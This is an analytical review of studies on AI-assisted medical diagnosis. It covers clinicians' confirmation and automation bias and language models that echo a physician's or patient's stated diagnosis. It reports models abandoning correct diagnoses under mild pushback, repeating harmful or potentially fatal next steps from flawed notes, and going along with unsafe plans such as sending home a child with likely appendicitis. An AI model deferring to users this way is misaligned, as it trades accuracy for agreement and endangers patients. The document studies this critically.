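Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, measured trust more directly than Rosbach and colleagues, who inferred a preference for matching advice from the numbers participants recorded. Mental-health professionals and psychology students read a vignette, made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a triage recommendation from a mock AI that the researchers controlled. Participants trusted the recommendation more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their diagnosis.

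Anyone who believes her own diagnosis already accepts advice that matches it. The finding about trust is more interesting, though it need not reflect a bias. If a psychologist has good reason to think a patient is depressed, an AI's different conclusion is some evidence that the AI is unreliable, and the better her judgment, the stronger that evidence is. Scepticism among experts would then be reasonable, if they really are experts. But the participants rated their own expertise, and an overconfident person would discount the AI in the same way.

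Participants saw different versions of the recommendation, but whether it matched their diagnosis also depended on which diagnosis they had chosen, which researchers cannot assign. People who choose the obvious diagnosis may differ from those who choose an unusual one in ways that also affect trust. The link between matching and trust is therefore partly correlational, even if the recommendations were randomly assigned.

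Police officers showed the same preference in *Just like I thought*, following AI recommendations that confirmed what they already believed. The researchers thought this could protect against faulty recommendations but also limit how far a fair AI could correct human prejudice. The second possibility is dangerous for a clinician whose working diagnosis is wrong, because she will be most sceptical of the AI when it could help her.

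### Surer of the same answer

Clinicians report that AI raises their confidence, including 96% and 97% of those in the two groups of the trial by Everett and colleagues. To test whether confidence changes when the diagnosis stays the same, researchers have to record both before and after the AI's advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) recorded both for ten radiology residents who had 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. Each resident read mammograms of 223 breasts (2,230 readings in total), rating suspicion on the standard BI-RADS scale, here from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely cancer), and their own confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they reassessed the same breasts while seeing their earlier answers and an AI's level of suspicion. The AI assessed only the images.

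The residents changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings (14.6%), the residents changed only their confidence. They gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason for 271 of those changes, and for only 18 did they say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed the classification, they cited an overlooked finding more than a third of the time. The residents seem to have looked at the image again in many of the cases where they changed the classification, and to have simply felt reassured in most of the cases where they changed only their confidence.

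The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with a panel of two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Confidence seems to have risen more than accuracy, although exact agreement is a strict measure, since nearly nine in ten readings were already within one category of the experts'. The residents also improved on the cases that matter most, recognising 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough to think about a biopsy, up from 72.0%. Cîrlig and colleagues did not separate the gains in confidence by whether the resident's answer was right, so it is unclear how many of those gains were in wrong answers.

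It is unclear how much of the residents' extra confidence came from the AI, because none of them reread the mammograms without it, and four weeks is a substantial amount of extra training for someone with three months' experience. Residents changed only their confidence at similar rates whatever the AI reported, in 14% of readings when it found nothing and 17% when it reported high suspicion. Reassurance could explain this if the AI mostly agreed with the residents in both cases, but so could a second look. The residents' stated reasons favour the AI as the explanation, but the questionnaire offered only three answers, and none was that the case seemed clearer the second time.

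Clinicians can change their answers just because they look at a case again, as the melanoma counts suggested. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians abandoned 46 correct diagnoses after seeing an AI's recommendation, and the AI had agreed with 33 of them. The mammography results therefore show that answers changed between readings, but not that the AI caused the changes.

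### Agreement decided by coin flip

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues randomized whether the AI agreed with each diagnosis, though their 81 participants were members of the public, most of them under 35. Each participant read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis, and the participant chose and rated again. The researchers had written every recommendation in advance. The software confirmed each participant's first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four.

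Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted it and in 1.2% when the AI confirmed it. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after a confirmation and fell by 0.09 after a contradiction. They took an estimated 4.7 seconds to give a final answer after a contradiction and 2.6 seconds after a confirmation. Because coin flips decided whether the AI confirmed or contradicted a diagnosis, case difficulty cannot explain these differences.

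Without a condition in which people answered twice with no advice, we can't tell whether agreement discouraged revisions. People rarely change an answer within a minute for no reason, so 1.2% may be the normal revision rate. The times are also hard to interpret, since contradiction may have slowed people down without confirmation speeding them up. The rise in confidence is more persuasive because people had rated the same diagnosis moments earlier, and it is hard to see why their confidence would have risen nearly a full point without the advice.

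The lopsided change in confidence isn't necessarily a sign of confirmation bias, although Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that it is, because an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as she gained after a confirmation. Suppose a clinician thinks her diagnosis is 50% likely and the other two 25% each, and believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, a confirmation should raise her confidence to 89%. A contradiction should lower the probability of her own diagnosis to 18% and raise that of the AI's to 73%, so she should switch, and end up more confident in her final answer than she was at the start.

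When the AI contradicted participants, their confidence rose slightly, by 0.24 points, on the 148 answers they changed and fell by 0.36 on the 176 they kept. We would expect a modest loss from people who thought little of the AI. Wrong advice can also make physicians more confident. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports a pilot study in which general practitioners received invented AI advice about skin lesions. Where that advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points while confidence rose by 5.7. This is not the usual result, since Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' confidence and one in which it did not. Wrong advice often contradicts a clinician who was right, so its average effect on confidence is little evidence of what happens when it agrees with one who was wrong.

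In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale when the software confirmed their choice. The software registered each choice before confirming or contradicting it, and it was as likely to confirm a poor choice as a good one. Its agreement therefore carried no information about the patient, though participants could not have known this.

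## How a clinician's diagnosis shapes the model's answer

A language model is more likely to agree with a physician's working diagnosis when she includes it in the prompt. How much more likely depends on the model, how its developers trained it and how she words the prompt. Unlike Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' software, language models are not programmed to agree with their users.

### Why a typed diagnosis changes the output

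A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, given all the text so far. That text includes the user's message, standing instructions from the hospital or vendor (the system prompt) and whatever the model has already written. Suppose the emergency physician types in the facts about her chest-pain patient and adds "probably a heart attack". Those words affect every probability and make "heart attack" more likely to be the first entry in the differential diagnosis. Once written, that entry also affects the rest of the answer, so the reasons that follow tend to support a heart attack. An instruction to analyse the case independently adds a sentence to the text but doesn't remove the physician's diagnosis.

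Some of this influence is reasonable, because a physician's opinion is evidence about the patient. Suppose the facts alone slightly favour a dissection over a heart attack, at odds of 9 to 8, and physicians name a heart attack twice as often when the patient has one as when he has a dissection. If the physician names a heart attack, a perfect reasoner would double its odds, making them 16 to 9 in its favour, and would be right to rank it first. But the physician would be wrong to treat that ranking as a second opinion, because she would be counting her own opinion twice.

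Training adds a less reasonable influence. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that this preference model scores highly. If people like answers that agree with them, agreement scores higher even when it is wrong. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that preference models do reward agreement. That research concerns chatbots in general, and the medical studies mostly adopt its explanation without testing it.

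### What agreement is worth

Suppose a clinician choosing between two diagnoses, such as melanoma and an ordinary mole, is right 66% of the time. An AI that sees only the picture is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Both are right in 52.8% of cases (0.66 × 0.80) and both are wrong in 6.8% (0.34 × 0.20), so they agree in 59.6% of cases. When they agree, she is right about 89% of the time (52.8 ÷ 59.6).

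Now suppose the AI sees her answer and repeats it in a random half of cases. It will then agree with 90% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones, so when it agrees, her chance of being right rises only to about 74%.

| How often the AI repeats her answer | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Her chance of being right after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 20% | 89% |
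| A quarter of the time | 85% | 40% | 80% |
| Half the time | 90% | 60% | 74% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 66% |

In the melanoma experiment, where the accuracies were similar but the mistakes overlapped, 85% of the answers that the AI agreed with were right.

Repetition also leaves more of her mistakes unchallenged. Of the 340 mistakes she makes in 1,000 cases, the independent AI contradicts 272, and the AI that repeats her diagnosis half the time contradicts 136. But when either AI contradicts her, she has about a 33% chance of being right. She can therefore give an objection from a model that has read her notes as much weight as one from an independent model, but she should give its agreement less weight.

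### Sixty-one published cases

Applying this arithmetic to a real model requires knowing how often the model repeats the clinician. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's lists overlapped with the physicians' far more when it had read theirs first (48% against 3%). Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed this up with a controlled simulation in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They started with 78 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are detailed accounts of difficult real patients, and excluded 17, mostly because nobody could have reached the diagnosis from the opening presentation alone.

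The researchers ran the remaining 61 cases through 21 variants of eight models, 20 times per case in each of three conditions. Variants of the same model differed in how much reasoning it did before answering. In the first condition, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's notes, taken from the published discussion, which listed the true diagnosis among several others and gave sensible next steps. In the third, the researchers deleted the true diagnosis from the notes and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might suggest. They used the system prompt to instruct the model to analyze the case independently and, when there were notes, not to mimic the clinician.

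Two competent readers of the same case will share some diagnoses, so Lopez and colleagues measured echoing as the increase in overlap once the model had seen the notes. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs without the notes and 93.5% with them. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the lists that real physicians had typed in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and the share of runs with at least three matching diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. Lopez and colleagues point out that a physician can see open agreement on the screen but cannot easily spot echoing.

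The expert's notes made every model variant more accurate. On average, the true diagnosis appeared in the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often. The gains ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 44.2 points for a Qwen3 model without reasoning. Much of this may be copying, since the notes contained the answer. Even a model that does some reasoning has an easier task when the notes turn an open question into a multiple-choice one. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their study design cannot distinguish copying from better reasoning.

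The notes without the true diagnosis lowered the models' accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and the loss was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 lost 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed (down 0.7 points at low reasoning and up 0.2 at high). GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings.

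In this third condition, the researchers planted an error in the clinician's notes, and the model made a mistake after reading them. Most experiments with clinicians cannot produce this kind of agreement. But the planted error was mild, because the imaginary clinician's list left out the right disease but was otherwise an expert's. A physician who is sure of one wrong diagnosis might mislead a model more. The models may also have been trained on some of these published cases, which would have made them harder to mislead.

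The inexperienced clinician's next steps could do more harm than the list. Clinicians rated 246 of them as potentially harmful, with harms ranging from mild to fatal. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 90% of the severe steps and 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 31% and 11%. Most models repeated a smaller share of the more dangerous steps, but GPT-4o repeated mild and severe ones at nearly the same rate. These percentages count a step that appeared in one run the same as a step that appeared in all 20, so they do not show how likely a physician is to see the bad advice in a single answer. Gemini 3 Pro suggested the harmful steps barely more often with the notes than without them.

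### When the clinician argues back

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when the clinician and the model disagree. They asked each model to choose one final diagnosis from a list that contained the right one. A scripted clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The table shows how often several models switched to the clinician's diagnosis.

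| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

If either the clinician or the model is right, Bayes' rule multiplies her odds of being right by the ratio in the last column when the model switches to her diagnosis. Persuading GPT-5 in a reasoning mode is decent evidence that she is right, while persuading GPT-4o is no evidence. But she will seldom persuade GPT-5 in that mode, and it kept its wrong diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the cases where an expert had argued for the right one. Lopez and colleagues call such models dogmatic.

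The effect of a clinician's supporting reasons varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct answer 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one and 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the Claude models may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgment.

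Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, found the same weakness in Claude models under gentler pressure. They asked ten models to diagnose 897 written cases and followed each answer with four increasingly sceptical messages, starting with one that expressed only mild confusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its diagnosis in 44% of cases after the first message and in 16% after the fourth. After all four messages, GPT-5 kept its diagnosis in 83% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 94%. The study counted every change of diagnosis, right or wrong, so these figures measure how consistent the models were, not how good their judgment was.

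On a second set of questions, with the answers yes, no or maybe, Kim and colleagues compared how often models abandoned right and wrong first answers. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. They interpret this as a sign that models defend wrong answers more confidently than right ones. The difference may instead come from the models' tendency to choose "maybe" and stick to it, since a sceptical user has less to dispute in a "maybe". If many of the wrong answers were "maybe", that would explain why GPT-5 kept more of them.

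### Reducing the echo

Because a model's answer varies from run to run, Lopez and colleagues' first remedy was to keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs. Averaged across models, the share of severely harmful steps that got through fell from 41.0% to 9.7%, and the share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps and kept 73.1%.

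Filtering by vote improves the results less than it appears to, because the figures before filtering count any step that appeared even once in 20 runs. A physician who asks once has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing a step that appears in two of the 20 runs, so she would not have seen most of what the filter removed. Voting removes occasional errors but keeps steps that the model echoes in most runs, which is why GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps and Llama 3.3 repeated 33.3%.

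The second remedy, which Lopez and colleagues tested on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, changes the wording. One version of the system prompt described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to omissions. Another version began the notes with a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, and a third combined the two. All three versions recovered the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to the faulty notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the true diagnosis in 73.0% of runs with the statement of uncertainty, compared with 67.3% without it and 70.5% with no notes. Across the three models, the share of harmful steps that recurred in most runs fell from 23.2% to 2.8% for mild harm and from 24.2% to 1.2% for moderate harm. The new wording did much less to move the true diagnosis to the top of the list, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly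 improved on that measure.

A physician who is confidently wrong will not type that she is unsure. Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty, but she would not flag any. The models kept their gains from the expert's notes under all three versions, however, so a hospital could probably add the statement of uncertainty to every message automatically and lose little.

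One version of the wording seemed to make GPT-5 worse, raising the share of potentially fatal steps it repeated at least once from 40.7% to 51.9%. The percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, so the change was from 11 to 14, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the wording did not reliably help GPT-5 with the most dangerous advice. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, found similar limits when they instructed five models to abstain, ask for more information or refuse where appropriate. On 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers, the share of inappropriate answers fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, but every model still gave them more than half the time.

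Lopez and colleagues expect more from retraining, and some evidence supports them. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with illogical requests, such as a note telling people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen, which is the same drug. The models could match the two names when asked. According to Mass General Brigham's summary of the work, *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, GPT models complied every time, and the lowest compliance rate among the five was 42%. After further training on such requests, two models rejected 99% to 100% of them and did about as well as before on general and medical tests. But swapped drug names are much easier to detect than a plausible wrong diagnosis, so this success may not carry over to a physician's notes.

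### Physicians' claims and patients' claims

Many tests of medical sycophancy do not attribute the wrong belief to a clinician, but who holds it affects the model's answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) attributed the same false claims to a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson in 1.2 million trials on five models that anyone can download. When the user challenged a correct answer, the models switched to the false claim 9.0% of the time if it was attributed to a physician and 5.1% if it was attributed to a layperson. When the claim came in the first message, the rates were 2.9% and 2.0%. Placing the verified answer in the system prompt lowered the overall rate after a challenge only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

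Giving more weight to a physician is sensible, since physicians are right more often than laypeople, but it makes the model less likely to catch a physician's mistake. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups on ten patient records, with escalating pressure to accept a false entry, including a claim that a named doctor had verified it. The newest models resisted better, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still occasionally accepted a falsehood. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), larger models were less easily swayed, but reasoning models sometimes justified a wrong answer that an authority had suggested.

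One question used by Handler and colleagues described a five-year-old with fever and the classic signs of appendicitis, then asked for notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the clinician's plan even with the safety instructions. In some cases they did so after naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, so a test that scored only the diagnosis could have passed those answers.

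When the user is a patient, the usual danger is that the model adopts the patient's self-diagnosis. In 1,391 cases, Manoranjan and colleagues had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. Nine models adopted the wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations on average, and in 32.1% when it was close to the correct one. In these close cases, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%, both with reasoning switched off.

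Manoranjan and colleagues also included two control patients who named no disease. One asked practical questions, and most models changed their diagnosis least often with this patient. The other only expressed mild doubt, and the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Doubt therefore caused much of the instability, whatever the patient believed. A clinician who asks a model whether it is sure may get a different diagnosis for the same reason, so the change by itself does not show that the model has found something new.

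Patients can also press for treatment. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients who demanded an unnecessary brain scan, antibiotics or opioids over ten exchanges. All 19 models had the relevant guidelines, but the rate at which they gave in ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

The patient studies can't be used to estimate how often a physician's notes will mislead a model, because patients usually describe their symptoms in everyday terms, while physicians supply test results and a trained opinion that is more often right. Tests that use only false claims are also limited, because a model that ignored every user would get a perfect score. Lopez and colleagues avoided this problem by including clinicians' correct diagnoses as well as mistaken ones. GPT-5's reasoning modes did well with the mistaken diagnoses but accepted the right diagnosis from an expert only about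 a quarter of the time.

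## What happened when trials gave clinicians wrong advice

Clinicians can also defer to AI, just as language models often defer to clinicians. Researchers usually study the effect of wrong advice by deliberately giving it to clinicians, and the losses they report range from about 12 to 60 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from trial design, especially whether researchers compared wrong advice with right advice or with no advice, and whether clinicians had already chosen a diagnosis when they saw the advice.

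### Planted errors in a chatbot's recommendations

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians got the recommendations as the model wrote them, and the other half got versions with errors the researchers had inserted for three of the six vignettes. The trial's registration, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should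 be able to identify.

Physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on the reasoning rubric, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and the share of cases in which physicians put the correct diagnosis first was 18.3 points lower with flawed advice. The trial was small, but the researchers designed it to detect a difference of 8 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

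These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three vignettes that contained them, the loss there was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

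*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025, registration entry) compares physicians given wrong advice with physicians given correct advice on the same three vignettes, and treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. This gap can overstate the bias, because a physician who ignored a flawed recommendation and then got the case wrong on her own would also widen it. Because no group worked without AI, the trial measures the effect of receiving wrong rather than correct advice, not the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice.

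It also can't show whether the AI changed anybody's mind, because the physicians did not record a diagnosis before they could read the recommendations. Nor is it a test of the training. Sánchez points out that every participant was trained, so 20 hours of instruction may have reduced the damage a great deal or not at all. (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a reminder.)

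### Radiologists and a made-up AI

An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is the usual benchmark for the harm that wrong advice can do. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with the help of what they believed was a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen every suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists saw each suggestion alongside the mammogram, so they had not committed to a rating beforehand.

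*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher, gives the group sizes. The very experienced radiologists had practised for more than 15 years on average.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
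| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was about twice as accurate as the others, but even they gave the wrong rating more often than not. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that leads to unnecessary tests in screening.

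These losses are probably larger than a clinic would see because, as Sánchez notes, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. A radiologist who has just seen ten good suggestions in a row, and who knows that no patient depends on the answer, has little reason to question the next one. The effect may not be specific to AI. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

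Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the patient as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. That number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only nine readers in the study, the very experienced group's stable results may partly reflect the particular people in it.

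### Wrong advice compared with no advice

The aneurysm study included a reading of the same scans without AI, which the mammogram experiment lacked. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to rate, the radiologists would have done worse on them even without the suggestions.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, collected unaided answers from a much larger group. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 people in Sweden, mostly physicians working or training in primary care, along with 78 medical students. For each image, participants chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same images in a new order, with probabilities that they believed came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which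 favoured the wrong diagnosis on three images.

Accuracy fell from 41% to 25% on those three images and rose from 67% to 83% on the other 18. With the AI's advice, participants were 58 points more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong, almost the same as the 60-point gap for the inexperienced radiologists. But 26 of the 58 points existed before anyone saw the advice, because the three images were harder. Correct advice on the other images added another 16. Wrong advice caused only the remaining 16 points, a little over a quarter of the gap.

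The mammogram results may not divide in the same proportions. A drop to 19.8% is hard to explain unless many radiologists followed the AI's suggestion, but the fall from 80% to 20% probably also reflects some effect of case difficulty and the loss of correct advice. The same caution applies to the physicians in Pakistan, although difficulty can't explain that gap because both groups diagnosed identical vignettes.

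On the three eardrum images with wrong advice, experienced physicians started out more accurate than medical students and stayed so, but their accuracy fell about as much. Physicians with at least 11 years of experience went from 56% to 36% correct, and medical students went from 35% to 17%. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced physicians more often. That is true by their measure, which compares how many right answers people abandoned with how many they kept.

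AI can also be wrong by failing to mark anything. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed the cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many such cases, but the same readers did much worse on them with AI than without it.

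### Suggestions that the physician could not see

Physicians can also make the AI's mistake without having seen its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often this happened, using a commercial assistant's own errors. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o. The assistant listened and produced a changing list of likely diagnoses, with questions to ask. Consultations were randomly assigned to show the physician this list (140) or to generate it but keep it hidden (120). After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses.

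The physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see it and in 19 of 47 when they could not. At the rate found when suggestions were hidden, about 21 of the 29 matching mistakes would have happened anyway, so seeing the suggestion might explain about eight. Without this comparison, physicians would seem to have copied more than half of the assistant's mistakes.

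The display may not explain even those. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points against the assistant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points in its favour to 36.8 points against it (p = 0.09). The result is compatible with no harm and with harm in more than a third of the consultations where the assistant was wrong. Reliably detecting a difference of the observed size would require roughly 140 wrong suggestions in each condition, nearly three times as many as this trial had.

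The comparison has another weakness. The physicians' questions determined what information the assistant received, and physicians who could see its suggestions may have asked different questions. The 51 consultations and the 47 may therefore have differed, even though the researchers randomized whether the suggestions were displayed.

Seeing a correct suggestion raised physicians' agreement with it about as much as seeing a wrong one did. Their first diagnosis matched the correct suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations when they could see it and in 47 of 73 when they could not, a difference of 18 percentage points. Subtracting these matches from all the correct first diagnoses in the trial leaves about 14 correct diagnoses in the 47 consultations with a hidden wrong suggestion and about 6 in the 51 with a visible one. This is a larger proportional drop in accuracy than we would expect from the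 match rates, but it is based on very few cases.

The assistant still helped on balance, because it was right more often than it was wrong. Physicians included the correct disease among their three diagnoses in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. The gain in correct first diagnoses was smaller and not statistically significant. Physicians did 7.7 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases, but the researchers rated a case as easy if physicians without the assistant had done well on it. Some of those cases will have looked easy only because the unassisted physicians got lucky, so the assisted group would tend to do worse on them even if the assistant had no effect.

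### Patients who recovered regardless of the AI's label

Physicians who use an AI for months see what happens to their patients, so they might eventually discover that it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity to it. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either group in the second.

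| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, without the drug | 70%, 20% | 70%, 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who received it | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
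| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them at the end. They rated the drug about 20 points more effective for the patients the AI had called sensitive, and they thought an ineffective drug worked. After treating all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely they had followed the labels.

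The physicians' own decisions made the AI's labels look right. With the average choices in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would have thought the AI's prediction was correct. To notice the error, she would have had to compare only the patients she had given the drug, about 27 in the first group and 17 in the second. Even then, the two recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance, so 60 patients were too few for a firm answer.

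It was harder to tell that the drug was useless among "highly sensitive" patients, because the average physician left only six or seven of them untreated. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are both close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels could be sensible, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and normally work with tested classifications. The final ratings are harder to excuse because the physicians had seen 60 outcomes by then. In practice, physicians would know more about the disease, but they would wait weeks for each outcome and rarely see a clean comparison between treated and untreated patients.

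### Anchoring on the AI or confirmation of the clinician

In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the disease was invented, so the physicians had no prior opinion for the AI to confirm. The AI's label was the first information they received about each patient, and they stayed too close to it, which makes this the clearest case of anchoring on the AI's answer. They then gathered evidence in a way that favoured the label, so they also showed confirmation bias, but toward the AI's opinion rather than their own.

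The mammogram experiment mostly shows the same thing. The researchers chose the wrong categories without knowing what each radiologist thought, and so many radiologists would rarely have chosen those categories on their own. The trial in Pakistan is less clear. Some physicians may already have been inclined to make a subtle, plausible error, which the AI's recommendation then supported. Because the trial has no record of initial diagnoses, there is no way to tell these physicians from those who took the error from the AI.

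The simulated consultations suggest how common each might be. Roughly 21 of the mistakes would have happened anyway, and in those cases a visible suggestion could have confirmed the physician's own error. She might have taken the other eight or so from the assistant. But the trial cannot show which group an individual physician belongs to.

Only Hedman and colleagues recorded clinicians' diagnoses before giving them advice. Their counts cover all 5,439 pairs of answers and fit the same eight-way grid as the melanoma data.

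| First answer | AI's answer | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
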